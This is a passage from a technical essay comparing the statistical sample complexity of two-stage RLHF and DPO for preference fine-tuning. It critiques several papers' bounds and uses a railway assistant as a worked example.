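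For DPO, Nika and colleagues also bound how much $D$ can exceed its value at the optimal regularized policy. Their stated bound is of order $d_P/n^{3/2}$, up to logarithms, but it omits a term of order $1/\sqrt n$ that appears in their proof. This term does not depend on dimension, so it does not affect the comparison of $d_R$ with $d_P$. Because of it, however, their argument cannot guarantee a $1/n$ rate for DPO's true reward, even at a fixed $\beta$.

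All of this assumes an exact solution to each optimization problem. Nika and colleagues also analyze $t$ steps of gradient descent. They find that the optimization error shrinks like $(1-1/n)^t$ for the reward fit and like $(1-\beta/n)^t/\beta$ for DPO, and conclude that the comparison still holds. The proof for the reward fit is faulty because it puts a positive lower bound on the gradient at every point, including the minimum, where the gradient can be zero. The curvature of the logistic loss still gives geometric convergence, at a rate that depends on the smallest positive eigenvalue of $\Sigma_R$. Extra steps require more computing time but no more labels, so the conclusion about sample size does not change.

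### The railway assistant under both bounds

With $d_R=10$, $d_P=1{,}000$ and $n=10{,}000$, the two-stage term $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ is 0.032. For DPO, the recommended $\beta=\sqrt{d_P/n}$ is 0.32, and the term $d_P/(\beta n)$ is also 0.32, ten times the two-stage term. The table shows how these terms change as $n$ grows, leaving out constants, coverage numbers and $D$. Its last column keeps $\beta$ at 0.1.

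| Comparisons | Two-stage RLHF | DPO, $\beta=\sqrt{d_P/n}$ | DPO, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0032 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |

With the recommended $\beta$, the company would need a million comparisons for DPO to match two-stage RLHF with ten thousand. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, the two methods perform equally well at ten million comparisons and DPO does better beyond that, though only on the part of the loss that excludes $D$.

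The errors in the rewards show the same contrast. For small reward differences, the typical error in a fitted difference is about $2\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of weights. That is 0.06 for the ten-weight reward model and 0.63 for DPO's implicit reward, though the second figure is rough because this large-sample formula is unreliable with only ten comparisons per weight. Since true differences are at most 1, the reward model can distinguish a clearly better answer about refunds from a worse one, but much of what DPO learns from these labels is noise.

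Including $D$ makes the result worse for DPO. Suppose the reference policy produces the best answer one time in twenty, so that $K=\log 20\approx 3$. DPO's lowest total is then $2\sqrt{3\times 0.1}\approx 1.1$, which exceeds the largest possible loss. At a million comparisons, this total falls to 0.11.

Even the lowest possible coverage numbers, 1.6 and 15.8, raise the two-stage term to 0.05 and the DPO term to 5 (with $\beta$ adjusted to suit), so the ratio between them grows from 10 to 100. The DPO figure is a worst case. If the staff compare answers close to those the finished assistant will write, the DPO figure without the coverage number is a better estimate.

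The minimum sample size is a constraint for this company. At $\beta=\sqrt{d_P/n}$, the number of comparisons cancels from the corrected condition, leaving $B^2\gtrsim \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P^\dagger)/d_P$, where the right side is at least $d_P/4=250$. Up to a constant, the policy class must allow weights of length about 16. If the engineers restrict the weights more tightly, the lower bound in Theorem 4.2 no longer applies, and DPO's error may be smaller than $d_P/(\beta n)$ because the restriction rules out part of the noise.

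## The argument that the gap comes from the model class and not from the method

The rates in Nika and colleagues' paper imply that the railway company needs about a hundred times as many comparisons for DPO as for two-stage RLHF. But their comparison changes both the method and the number of weights that the labels must determine, which is ten for two-stage RLHF and 1,000 for DPO. If the number of weights accounts for the whole difference, two-stage learning has no statistical advantage of its own, and DPO would do equally well with a policy class as small as the reward class.

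### When the two classes match

Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods return the same policy when the reward class and the policy class correspond one to one. Every policy has an implicit reward, so any policy class $\Pi$ defines a matching reward class:

$$\mathcal F_\Pi=\left\{\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} : \pi\in\Pi\right\}.$$

Suppose two-stage RLHF fits its reward within $\mathcal F_\Pi$, and both methods solve their optimization problems exactly. The first stage of RLHF then minimizes the same loss as DPO over the same set of functions. If the minimizer is unique, the fitted reward is the implicit reward of the DPO policy $\tilde\pi$:

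$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\tilde\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

The second stage finds the policy in $\Pi$ with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution proportional to $\mu\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. Substituting $\hat r$ shows that this distribution is $\tilde\pi$. Since $\tilde\pi$ is in $\Pi$, the second stage returns it.

The main theorem of Swamy and colleagues covers a simpler objective, which rewards randomness (entropy) instead of closeness to a reference policy. Their version with a reference policy also assumes that the best fit among all possible policies lies in $\Pi$. This assumption is demanding because if a response appears in only one comparison and loses, the unrestricted fit gives it zero probability, which no log-linear policy can do. Shi and colleagues avoid the assumption by matching the classes through implicit rewards, as above. They show that the two methods then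 do equally well even when neither class contains the truth. They state the result for unlimited data, but the argument above works for any dataset.

The two methods have equal error rates and also make the same mistakes. Suppose a prompt has two responses, which $\mu$ chooses equally often. The first wins 60 of 100 comparisons, although its true chance of winning is 55%. The reward model fits a difference of $\log(60/40)=0.41$, and with $\beta=0.5$ the second stage gives the first response odds of $\exp(0.41/0.5)=2.25$, or a probability of 69%. DPO fits the odds so that $\beta$ times their logarithm equals 0.41, which also gives 2.25. The optimal probability is 60%, so both methods overshoot by nine percentage points.

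### What a reward model can add to the comparisons

Swamy and colleagues also make the point with the data-processing inequality, which states that no computation on a dataset can increase the information it carries about its source. Two-stage RLHF computes the reward model from the comparisons, so the reward model cannot contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons lack. The responses that the policy generates in the second stage add no human judgments either, because the reward model scores them.

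Neither method can make up for missing comparisons. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem with two responses in which the reference policy almost never produces the better one. Online DPO collects new comparisons of its own outputs in every round, but with constant probability its regularized gap still stays at 1/8 or more for $\tfrac12\exp(1/(8\beta))$ rounds, or about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. The paper remarks that ordinary DPO and two-stage RLHF fail for the same reason.

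However, the inequality limits only the best possible use of the data, and a particular method may fall well short of that limit, so it does not prove that a reward model is useless. A statistician who drops irrelevant variables from a regression only discards information, yet often gets better estimates because she knows which variables to drop. In the railway example, the corresponding knowledge is that ten scores determine the reward. The labels do not contain this fact. The engineers supplied it to only one of the two methods, when they chose the reward features.

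### DPO with the reward features

To give DPO the same knowledge, the engineers can build the policy from the reference policy and the reward features:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\mu(y\mid x)\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\mu(y'\mid x)\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y'))},\qquad \theta\in\mathbb R^{d_R}.$$

This policy has $d_R$ free parameters. In its log-ratio to the reference policy, $\mu$ cancels, and the implicit reward is $\beta\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The DPO loss becomes

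$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(\beta\theta^\top\bar\phi_i\big)=\mathcal L_{\text{RLHF}}(\beta\theta).$$

This is the loss for fitting the reward model, with $\omega$ renamed $\beta\theta$. If both methods place the same constraints on $\omega$ and $\beta\theta$, DPO finds $\tilde\theta=\hat\omega/\beta$. The second stage of RLHF, applied to the reward $\hat\omega^\top\phi$, gives the same policy, $\mu\exp(\hat\omega^\top\phi/\beta)$ after normalization. The upper bound for two-stage RLHF therefore also applies to DPO, and it depends on $d_R$ and $\Lambda_R$ but not on $d_P$.

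The restriction does not reduce accuracy, since the class contains the optimal regularized policy for every linear reward, at $\theta^*=\omega^*/\beta$. The reference policy also no longer has to be log-linear, because the formula uses $\mu$ directly instead of approximating it with features.

Shi and colleagues note in passing that when the reward and the policy share their features and the policy multiplies the reference policy in this way, both methods have the same optimal weights and the same sample complexity. They draw no conclusion from this about the bounds of Nika and colleagues. They then turn to policies that generate text one token at a time, where they do find a difference between the methods.

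Under the span condition, the restricted policies have weights $\theta_\mu+M^\top\omega/\beta$ and form a $d_R$-dimensional slice of the $d_P$-dimensional policy class. Unrestricted DPO uses its extra labels to learn the other $d_P-d_R$ directions. Some of these are needed to represent $\mu$, for instance to spell station names, and others may serve neither $\mu$ nor the reward. The engineers already have $\mu$, so they have no reason to relearn it from human labels, as unrestricted DPO does.

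In the large-sample calculation that gave an error of about $d_P/(\beta n)$, each direction contributes $1/(\beta n)$. For the railway assistant, 990 of the 1,000 directions lie outside the slice, so they account for 99% of DPO's regularized gap. The restricted version fits only the ten weights on the staff's scores. If the fitted weight on mentioning the refund rule is 0.2 and $\beta=0.1$, an answer that scores one point higher than its rival on this item, and the same on the other nine, has its odds against that rival multiplied by $e^2\approx7.4$. Everything else about the answers, including grammar and station names, stays the same as in the reference policy.

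Conversely, if the company replaces the ten scores with a reward model that is linear in all 1,000 hidden-layer numbers, two-stage RLHF has 1,000 weights to estimate and returns the same policy as unrestricted DPO. The two-stage bound now covers all four cases. The table gives its main term, $\sqrt{d/n}$, for $n=10{,}000$, leaving out constants, coverage numbers and $D$.

| Method | Ten scores | 1,000 hidden-layer numbers |
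|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| DPO | 0.032 | 0.32 |

The error changes tenfold with the features but does not change with the method. Nika and colleagues compare the top left cell with the bottom right one.

### Classes without a dimension

The argument does not depend on linearity. For general model classes, theorists often replace the number of features with the logarithm of the number of functions in the class. Suppose $\mathcal R$ is a finite set of reward functions that contains the true reward, and people compare pairs drawn independently from some distribution. Let $P_r(o)$ be the probability that reward $r$ gives to an outcome $o$. A wrong reward can win the fit only if it makes the observed outcomes at least as probable as the true reward does. Markov's inequality, applied to the square root of the likelihood ratio, limits the chance of this:

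$$\Pr\left(\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{P_r(o_i)}{P_{r^*}(o_i)}\ge1\right)\le\big(1-h^2(r)\big)^n\le e^{-n\,h^2(r)},$$

where

$$h^2(r)=\frac12\,\mathbb E\sum_o\left(\sqrt{P_r(o)}-\sqrt{P_{r^*}(o)}\right)^2$$

is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the predictions of $r$ are from the true preference probabilities. Adding up these chances over all members of $\mathcal R$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every reward with $h^2(r)\ge\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/n$ fits worse than the truth. The fitted reward must therefore have a smaller distance. If reward differences stay between −1 and 1, the sigmoid's minimum slope of 0.197 converts this into a bound on the rewards themselves:

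$$\mathbb E\Big[\big((\hat r-r^*)(x,y_1)-(\hat r-r^*)(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{52\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The logarithm of the class's size takes the place of the dimension. If each of $d$ weights takes up 16 bits, the class has $2^{16d}$ members, and the natural logarithm of its size is about $11d$.

For DPO, the same count runs over policies. Xie and colleagues define DPO for an arbitrary policy class and write each policy as

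$$\pi_f(y\mid x)=\mu(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{f(x,y)-V_f(x)}{\beta}\right),\qquad V_f(x)=\beta\log\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{f(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

When a whole response counts as one choice, $f-V_f$ is the implicit reward, so choosing a policy class means choosing a set of functions $f$. If the class contains the optimal regularized policy and the implicit reward differences also stay between −1 and 1, the same proof bounds DPO's reward error with $\log|\Pi|$ in place of $\log|\mathcal R|$. $\log|\Pi|$ may be far larger than $\log|\mathcal R|$ if $f$ ranges over everything a large policy network can express. But if $f$ ranges only over $\mathcal R$, each reward yields one policy, so $|\Pi|\le|\mathcal R|$ and DPO's guarantee is at least as good.

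Swamy and colleagues reach the same conclusion when there are as many candidate rewards as candidate policies. They point out that Ng and Russell, in their classic 2000 argument for learning rewards, assumed that there are far fewer rewards than policies. They also warn that such counting arguments often predict the behavior of deep networks poorly.

### What the restriction requires in practice

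A defender of two-stage learning can accept this mathematics and still object that nobody can use the restricted policy class without a reward model. The normalizer cancels while DPO fits the ten weights, but it matters again when the assistant generates an answer. The formula assigns probabilities to whole texts, but a language model writes one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the normalizer includes about $10^{470}$ terms just for texts of 100 tokens.

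The assistant can avoid computing the sum by drafting answers with the reference policy and accepting each one with probability $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's fitted reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest fitted reward for that question. Accepted answers follow the restricted policy exactly. The expected number of drafts per accepted answer is at most one divided by the probability that the reference policy gives to the highest-scoring answers. If that probability is one in twenty, the railway assistant needs at most 20 drafts per answer on average. On a task where it is one in a million, the assistant may need up to a million. To avoid drafting so many answers, the company would train a language model to produce the reweighted distribution directly, which is the second stage of RLHF.

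The alternative is to restrict the policy network's weights. In the log-linear class, the engineers would have to work out the matrix $M$ beforehand to do this. In a network with many layers, the permitted weights are those for which the log-ratio to $\mu$ is, on every possible text, a weighted sum of the ten scores plus a constant for each prompt, and no simple formula describes that set of weights.

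Swamy and colleagues prove that, for any subset of the reward class, two-stage RLHF restricted to that subset returns the same policy as maximum likelihood over the policies that are optimal for its members. This holds provided that the second stage is lossless and the implicit reward of the fitted policy belongs to the subset. They see no clear way to restrict the policy to this set except by learning a reward and then optimizing it. A small reward model imposes the restriction automatically, because the target of the second stage is always a policy that is optimal for some reward in the small class. Engineers can choose a small reward network without knowing which features it will learn or how the policy network would represent them.

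This reply does not refute the statistical claim that both methods need the same number of labels under the same restriction. It also depends on the reward model being small. Reward models usually have the same architecture as the policy, in which case their size imposes no restriction. Yet two-stage training still performed better when Swamy and colleagues tested nearly matched networks. They attribute this to real rewards being simple enough for even a large reward model to learn from fewer comparisons.

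## The argument that a policy is harder to learn than the reward behind it

Engineers can shrink the policy class to match the reward class only if they know which policies to keep. That is hard when a response consists of many successive choices, because a good policy has to contain more information than the reward does. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to choose the first word before the rest of the answer exists, so its choice must reflect where each option tends to lead. For example, a passenger can check within seconds that an itinerary reaches Vienna by 6 p.m., but planning one requires searching the timetable, and the first train matters mainly because of the connections it leaves open.

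On this view, the policy dimension exceeds the reward dimension because of the task itself, whatever features the engineers pick. Nika and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues each give a version of the argument. Of the three, only Shi and colleagues prove that the methods can need different numbers of labels when the reward and the policy have the same number of parameters.

### Many decisions under one reward

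Nika and colleagues extend their bounds from single choices to deterministic Markov decision processes, in which taking action $y$ in state $x$ always leads to the same next state $T(x,y)$, as when a language model appends a token (a word or part of a word) to a text. Each step gives a reward $r^*(x,y)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. People compare two whole trajectories from the same starting state, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to the trajectories' discounted returns, $\sum_t \gamma^t r^*(x_t,y_t)$.

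The reward stage hardly changes. With a linear reward, the return of a trajectory is $\omega^\top\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(x_t,y_t)$, so the loss is still a logistic regression with $d_R$ coefficients, however long the trajectories are. Theorem 7.1 therefore has the same form as the earlier bound:

$$G(\hat d) = D(\hat d) + \tilde\Theta\left(\Lambda'_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\right),$$

where $\hat d$ describes the learned behavior and $\Lambda'_R$ is the coverage number for the summed features. The hidden constant can be much larger than before. Returns can differ by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$, and the sigmoid is so flat there that the curvature factor rises from about 5 to about 22,000. DPO learns from the same labels and has the same difficulty, so this does not affect the comparison.

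DPO is harder to extend, because a policy influences which states it will face. Nika and colleagues therefore work with the occupancy measure $d(x,y)$, the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action $y$ in state $x$. They also apply the KL penalty to occupancy measures instead of policies. An occupancy measure must balance the flow into and out of every state, which adds one Lagrange multiplier per state. If $U(x)$ denotes that multiplier, with its sign chosen suitably, the optimum $d^*$ satisfies

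$$\beta\log\frac{d^*(x,y)}{d^\mu(x,y)} = r^*(x,y)+\gamma\,U(T(x,y))-U(x)-\beta,$$

where $d^\mu$ is the occupancy measure of the reference policy. The multiplier acts as a value function: it measures how much the regularized objective would rise if more trajectories started in $x$.

When we sum this equation along a trajectory with weights $\gamma^t$, the values cancel in pairs and leave only $-U(x_0)$. Both trajectories in a comparison start at $x_0$, so that term cancels too, and the DPO loss contains only the log-ratios of occupancy measures. The values cancel in pairs only if transitions are deterministic. Otherwise, the equation would contain the expected value of the next state instead of the value of the state the trajectory reached.

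The paper then assumes that occupancy measures are log-linear in $d_M$ features, so they are proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\psi'(x,y))$ over all state–action pairs. DPO is again a logistic regression, now with $d_M$ coefficients. Theorem 7.2 extends the earlier DPO bound to this setting, so the error is of order $d_M/(\beta n)$.

The equation for $d^*$ shows why $d_M$ may be large. The features must represent the reward, the reference policy's behavior and the value function $U$. Consider a maze of 400 cells with a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. A single feature describes this reward, but the value of a cell depends on its shortest path to the exit, and moving one wall can change that path for half the cells.

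The policy is also harder to learn for a geometric reason. Each reward in the linear class has one optimal occupancy measure, so these measures form a set with at most $d_R$ degrees of freedom. This set was a flat slice of the policy class in the single-choice setting, but here it is curved because $U$ is not linear in the reward weights. A log-linear class that contains the whole set may therefore need many more than $d_R$ dimensions.

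These considerations make a gap plausible, but the theorems do not establish one. Nika and colleagues treat $d_M$ as given and argue only that the reward dimension can be smaller. If an engineer had already solved the maze and supplied the distance to the exit as a feature, a few dimensions might be enough to represent the policy. The dimension $d_M$ may also overstate how much DPO has to learn. For most values of $\theta$, no policy produces the corresponding occupancy measure. The flow constraints rule out these values, and with them some of the directions in which noisy labels could push the estimate.

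### Searching among policies that suit a simple reward

Swamy and colleagues ask why the strongest results in fine-tuning come from two-stage training, even though a reward model adds no information to the comparisons. They test several explanations and find most support for one that depends on a generation–verification gap, meaning that good answers are easier to recognize than to produce. They suggest that on tasks with this gap, a fairly simple reward model is enough and can be learned quickly from comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

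At 16 bits per weight, a policy with 1,000 weights has $2^{16{,}000}$ possible settings, and a reward with ten weights has $2^{160}$. Each reward has one optimal regularized policy, so at most $2^{160}$ policies can be optimal for one of these rewards. The error bound for finite classes depends on the logarithm of their size, so choosing among these policies takes about a hundredth as many comparisons as choosing among all $2^{16{,}000}$ settings, even if the chosen policy uses all 1,000 weights.

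The saving is in labels, not computing time. Some puzzles take a computer years to solve but only a second to check. If the checking rule is simple, a few labels may be enough to learn it, and the search for a solution then requires no further human judgments. The search takes just as long, but it happens in the second stage, which uses prompts and computation instead of labels. The hypothesis also implies that two-stage learning should lose its advantage on tasks where judging an answer is as complicated as writing it.

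### What a policy must represent at each token

Shi and colleagues give a more exact account of what makes the policy complicated. A language model defines the probability of a response as a product of next-token probabilities. The optimal regularized policy, by contrast, is a formula for whole responses, $\mu(y\mid x)\exp(r^*(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. To obtain its next-token probabilities, we add up the formula over every possible way of finishing the text. This gives

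$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\propto\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\exp\left(\frac{q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\beta}\right),$$

$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\mu}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r^*(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\,\Big|\,x,y_{\le t}\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ are the tokens so far and the expectation runs over the endings that the reference policy would write. At the last token nothing remains to be written, and $q^*$ is simply the reward. At every earlier token it is a soft value: an average over possible endings that gives extra weight to good ones. Shi and colleagues state the same quantity as a recursion from each token to the next, following later work by Rafailov and colleagues.

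Suppose a passenger asks for a refund, and an answer has reward 1 if it states the applicable rule and 0 if it does not. The assistant can open with "Your ticket" or "In general". After the first opening the reference policy goes on to state the rule 90% of the time, and after the second only 10% of the time. The reward attaches no importance to the opening. However, at $\beta=0.5$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of "Your ticket" by

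$$\frac{0.9\,e^{2}+0.1}{0.1\,e^{2}+0.9}\approx 4.1.$$

Now suppose further training on ordinary text raises the second figure from 10% to 50%. The correct multiplier falls to 1.6, although nobody's preferences have changed. A reward model fitted to the old comparisons is still correct, but the policy's adjustment to the first token is out of date.

This is what Shi and colleagues mean when they write that the policy's target entangles the reward with the reference policy. They conclude that a policy network has a harder task than a reward model of the same size and is less likely to be able to represent its target. In their view, this also explains why developers can often use a small reward model but not a very small policy.

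The conclusion is reasonable, but the formula alone does not prove it. The token log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, add up to $r^*(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$, so the comparisons depend only on the reward of each whole response. The soft values matter because the probabilities at each position must add up to one. How much they complicate the policy depends on the policy's features. The reference network already generates the endings, so its hidden layers may encode much of the information about them that $q^*$ requires.

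### A task with two tokens

To prove a difference in sample size, Shi and colleagues construct a task in which every response consists of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$. The first position has $d$ features, $\psi(a)$, and the second also has $d$, written $\psi(a,b)$. The reward model and the policy use the same features, with weights $\theta_0$ for the first position and $\theta_1$ for the second:

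$$r_\theta(a,b)=\beta\left[\theta_0^\top\psi(a)+\theta_1^\top\psi(a,b)\right],$$

$$\pi_\theta(a)\propto\mu(a)\,e^{\theta_0^\top\psi(a)},\qquad \pi_\theta(b\mid a)\propto\mu(b\mid a)\,e^{\theta_1^\top\psi(a,b)}.$$

Each has $2d$ weights, so $d_R=d_P$ and a comparison of nominal dimensions would predict no difference between the methods.

In the true reward, the first-position weights are a sparse vector $s$ with only $k$ nonzero entries, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. The second-position weights are $e_1$, which is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the others. The construction depends on the features of the second position,

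$$\psi(a,b)=\psi(b)+\left(u^\top\psi(a)\right)e_1,$$

where $u$ is a fixed vector that may have $d$ nonzero entries. The first feature of the second token therefore includes a bonus, $u^\top\psi(a)$, that depends only on the first token.

The reward model represents this bonus with its second-position weight. The policy cannot, because the bonus is the same for every $b$ and cancels when the second token's probabilities are normalized. The policy must instead favor first tokens with a large bonus. In the formula for $q^*$, the soft value of $a$ is $\beta u^\top\psi(a)$ plus a constant, since the reference policy's second token does not depend on its first. The optimal policy therefore has first-position weights $s+u$. For example, if $d=4$, $s=(0,\,0.6,\,0,\,0)$ and $u=(0.3,\,-0.2,\,0.1,\,0.4)$, the reward model has one nonzero first-position weight, while the policy's first-position weights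 are $(0.3,\,0.4,\,0.1,\,0.4)$, all four of them nonzero.

The dataset contains only comparisons between doubled tokens, such as $aa$ against $a'a'$. Both methods receive the correct second-position weights, $e_1$, and learn only $\theta_0$. If $z_i=\psi(a_i^w)-\psi(a_i^l)$ is the difference in features for comparison $i$, the modelled log-odds are

$$\beta(\theta_0+u+e_1)^\top z_i\ \text{ for the reward model},\qquad \beta(\theta_0+e_1)^\top z_i\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

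Reward modeling and DPO both run a logistic regression on the same labels with the same $d$ features. The reward model's regression includes the known term $\beta u^\top z_i$, so the vector left to estimate is sparse. DPO's regression lacks that term, so the vector it has to estimate is dense.

### The error in the learned reward

Theorem 10 of Shi and colleagues bounds the mean squared error of the fitted reward differences on the compared pairs. Its sparse rates come from *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025). The table below omits constants and the dependence on the failure probability.

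| What the method fits | Estimator | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | At most $k$ nonzero weights ($\ell_0$ constraint) | At most $k\log d/n$ |
| Reward model | Penalty on the sum of absolute weights ($\ell_1$) | At most $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ |
| DPO policy | Maximum likelihood | At most $d/n$ |
| DPO policy | Any estimator | At least $d/n$ |

The theorem assumes that the features and weights have bounded norm and that the comparisons cover all $d$ directions about equally, so that every eigenvalue of the feature-difference matrix is of order $1/d$. The lower bound for DPO also requires $n$ to be at least of order $d^2$, or $d^2\log d$ with the logarithmic factor included.

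The $\ell_0$ rate includes two sources of error. Estimating $k$ weights adds $k/n$, by the argument that gave $d_R/n$ for a full linear reward. Identifying which weights matter adds more, because there are many possible sets. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets, and the logarithm of that number is 54. The term $k\log d$ covers both sources and equals 69, compared with 1,000 for DPO. The reward model therefore needs about a fourteenth as many comparisons, provided its estimator uses the sparsity. Without the sparsity constraint, maximum likelihood gives the reward model the same $d/n$ rate as DPO.

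No practical algorithm can try $10^{23}$ sets one by one. The $\ell_1$ penalty avoids this search by giving a convex problem that computers can solve quickly, but its stated rate does not separate the methods. The bound $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ is smaller than $d/n$ only if $n<d^2/(k\log d)$, and the lower bound for DPO applies only once $n$ reaches about $d^2$.

A better choice of penalty solves this problem under the theorem's own assumptions. Yao, He and Gastpar use a penalty weight of order $\sqrt{\log d/n}$, which is large enough to outweigh the noise for any features of bounded length. Here the covariance matrix has eigenvalues of order $1/d$, so the noise in each coordinate of the gradient is only of order $1/\sqrt{dn}$, and a weight $\gamma_1$ of order $\sqrt{\log d/(dn)}$ is enough. Let $\Delta$ be the error in the reward weights, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix and $c$ the curvature constant.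 The usual argument for $\ell_1$ penalties then gives

$$c\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2\le\tfrac32\gamma_1\sqrt k\,\|\Delta\|_2\lesssim\gamma_1\sqrt{kd}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma,$$

and hence $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2\lesssim\gamma_1^2kd$, which is of order $k\log d/n$. The method that computers can run therefore has the same guarantee as the exhaustive search.

### The loss in policy value

Theorem 11 converts these errors into regularized gaps. With constants omitted, the bounds for two-stage RLHF with the $\ell_0$ constraint and for DPO are

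$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi)\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{kd\log d}{n}},\qquad \mathcal G(\tilde\pi)\gtrsim\frac{d^2}{n}\quad\text{for } n\gtrsim d^2.$$

The extra powers of $d$ come from coverage, since the comparisons test each direction only weakly. The bounds separate the methods when the upper bound for RLHF is smaller than the lower bound for DPO. Squaring both sides gives $kd\log d/n<d^4/n^2$, so the condition is

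$$d^2\lesssim n\lesssim\frac{d^3}{k\log d}.$$

For $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, this range runs from about one million to 14 million comparisons, or starts at seven million if the logarithm in the lower limit is kept. Without the logarithm, the upper bound is 0.15 and the lower bound is 0.33 at three million comparisons. At 100 million they are 0.026 and 0.010, and the theorem no longer shows which method is better. With the stated $\ell_1$ rate, the upper bound becomes $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}\sqrt d$, and the condition becomes $n\lesssim d^2/(k\log d)^{1/3}$. This is below the range's lower limit of $d^2$, so the range is empty.

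The upper end of the $\ell_0$ range is an artifact of the proof. The RLHF policy in this task is log-linear, with first-position weights $\hat\theta_0+u$, so the smoothness argument behind the DPO bound also applies to it. That argument gives a gap of order $kd\log d/n$, which is below $d^2/n$ for every $n$ if $k\log d<d$.

A more serious weakness of the lower bound is that, in the formal version of Theorem 11, the vocabulary and the reference policy depend on DPO's error. The proof takes the difference between the estimated and true weights, adds tokens whose features point exactly in that direction, and then chooses $\mu$ so that the optimal policy uses those tokens most of the time. In practice, the vocabulary is fixed before anyone collects labels. Shi and colleagues adopted this construction because the constant $\kappa$ in Nika and colleagues' lower bound may depend on the dimension.

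In a large-sample calculation with a fixed vocabulary, the variance of DPO's error is of order $d/(\beta^2n)$ in every direction. The gap is about $\beta/2$ times the squared error, weighted by how much the features of the first token vary under the optimal policy. The feature variances sum to at most a constant over all $d$ directions because the features have bounded length. The expected gap is therefore at most of order $d/(\beta n)$, so the theorem's $d^2/n$ is too large for any environment fixed in advance.

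RLHF still has an advantage. If the optimal policy's tokens vary in the same way as the compared tokens, DPO's gap is about $d/(\beta n)$ and sparse RLHF's is at most of order $k\log d/(\beta n)$. The ratio is the same as for the reward errors, about 14 in the example.

### Whether a direct method could use the sparsity

A direct method that used the same information would avoid the lower bound. The vector $u$ is part of the feature map $\psi(a,b)$, which both the policy and the reward model use. The engineers could therefore restrict DPO to weights that differ from $u$ in at most $k$ entries. Substituting $\theta_0=u+\theta_0'$, with $\theta_0'$ sparse, turns DPO's log-odds into those of the reward model, so the two methods have the same error of order $k\log d/n$ and return the same policy. Shi and colleagues define an estimator in their appendix that searches near a given vector in this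 way, but they apply it only to the reward model.

The words "any estimator" in Theorem 10 are thus too broad. The lower bound considers the worst case over all vectors $s+u$ of limited length, as if DPO had no information about $u$. The upper bound for the reward model takes $u$ as known. If the engineers withheld $u$ from the reward model as well, by giving it the plain features $\psi(a)$ and $\psi(b)$, the true reward would be

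$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\left[(s+u)^\top\psi(a)+\psi(b)_1\right],$$

where $\psi(b)_1$ is the first feature of $b$. Its weights are exactly as dense as the policy's, and both methods would have an error of order $d/n$.

The construction also works in reverse. If $s$ is dense but $s+u$ is sparse, the policy has simpler weights than the reward model, and sparse DPO needs fewer labels than RLHF. Theorem 10 therefore proves that a policy can lose the simple structure of a reward, but not that policies are generally more complicated than rewards.

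Nor does the task show the mixing of reward and reference policy that motivated it, since the reference policy's second token is independent of the first. A small change puts this right. Let the second position have the plain features $\psi(b)$, and let the reference policy's choice of $b$ depend on $a$ in such a way that

$$\log\mathbb E_{b\sim\mu(\cdot\mid a)}\left[e^{\psi(b)_1}\right]=u^\top\psi(a)+\text{constant}.$$

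This is possible if $\psi(b)_1$ varies enough over the vocabulary. The true reward, $\beta[s^\top\psi(a)+\psi(b)_1]$, is now sparse in the plain features. The optimal policy still depends on the weights $s+u$, because some first tokens make good second tokens more likely under $\mu$, just as one opening made a correct refund answer more likely. The same rates follow, but the weights are now dense because of the reference policy.

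A direct method can still use the sparsity in this version, but the engineers have to estimate $u$ by sampling second tokens from the reference policy and averaging $e^{\psi(b)_1}$. This takes extra computation but no human labels. Penalizing the policy's own weights instead would not work, because $s+u$ is dense and a sparse policy could not represent it.

The calculation is this easy only because both methods already have the correct second-position weights. If those weights, $w$, must also be learned, the soft value of a first token becomes $\beta\log\mathbb E_{b\sim\mu(\cdot\mid a)}[e^{w^\top\psi(b)}]$, which varies nonlinearly with $w$. With three or more tokens, each soft value also contains the soft values of the tokens that follow. Shi and colleagues expect their intuition to hold with longer sequences, though their theorems do not extend directly beyond two tokens.

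For realistic responses, a direct method that exploited a simple reward would thus have to recompute the soft values for each reward it considered while fitting the comparisons, which means solving the policy-optimization problem each time. Two-stage RLHF fits the simple reward first and then solves that problem once.

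## Whether the two error rates can be compared as stated

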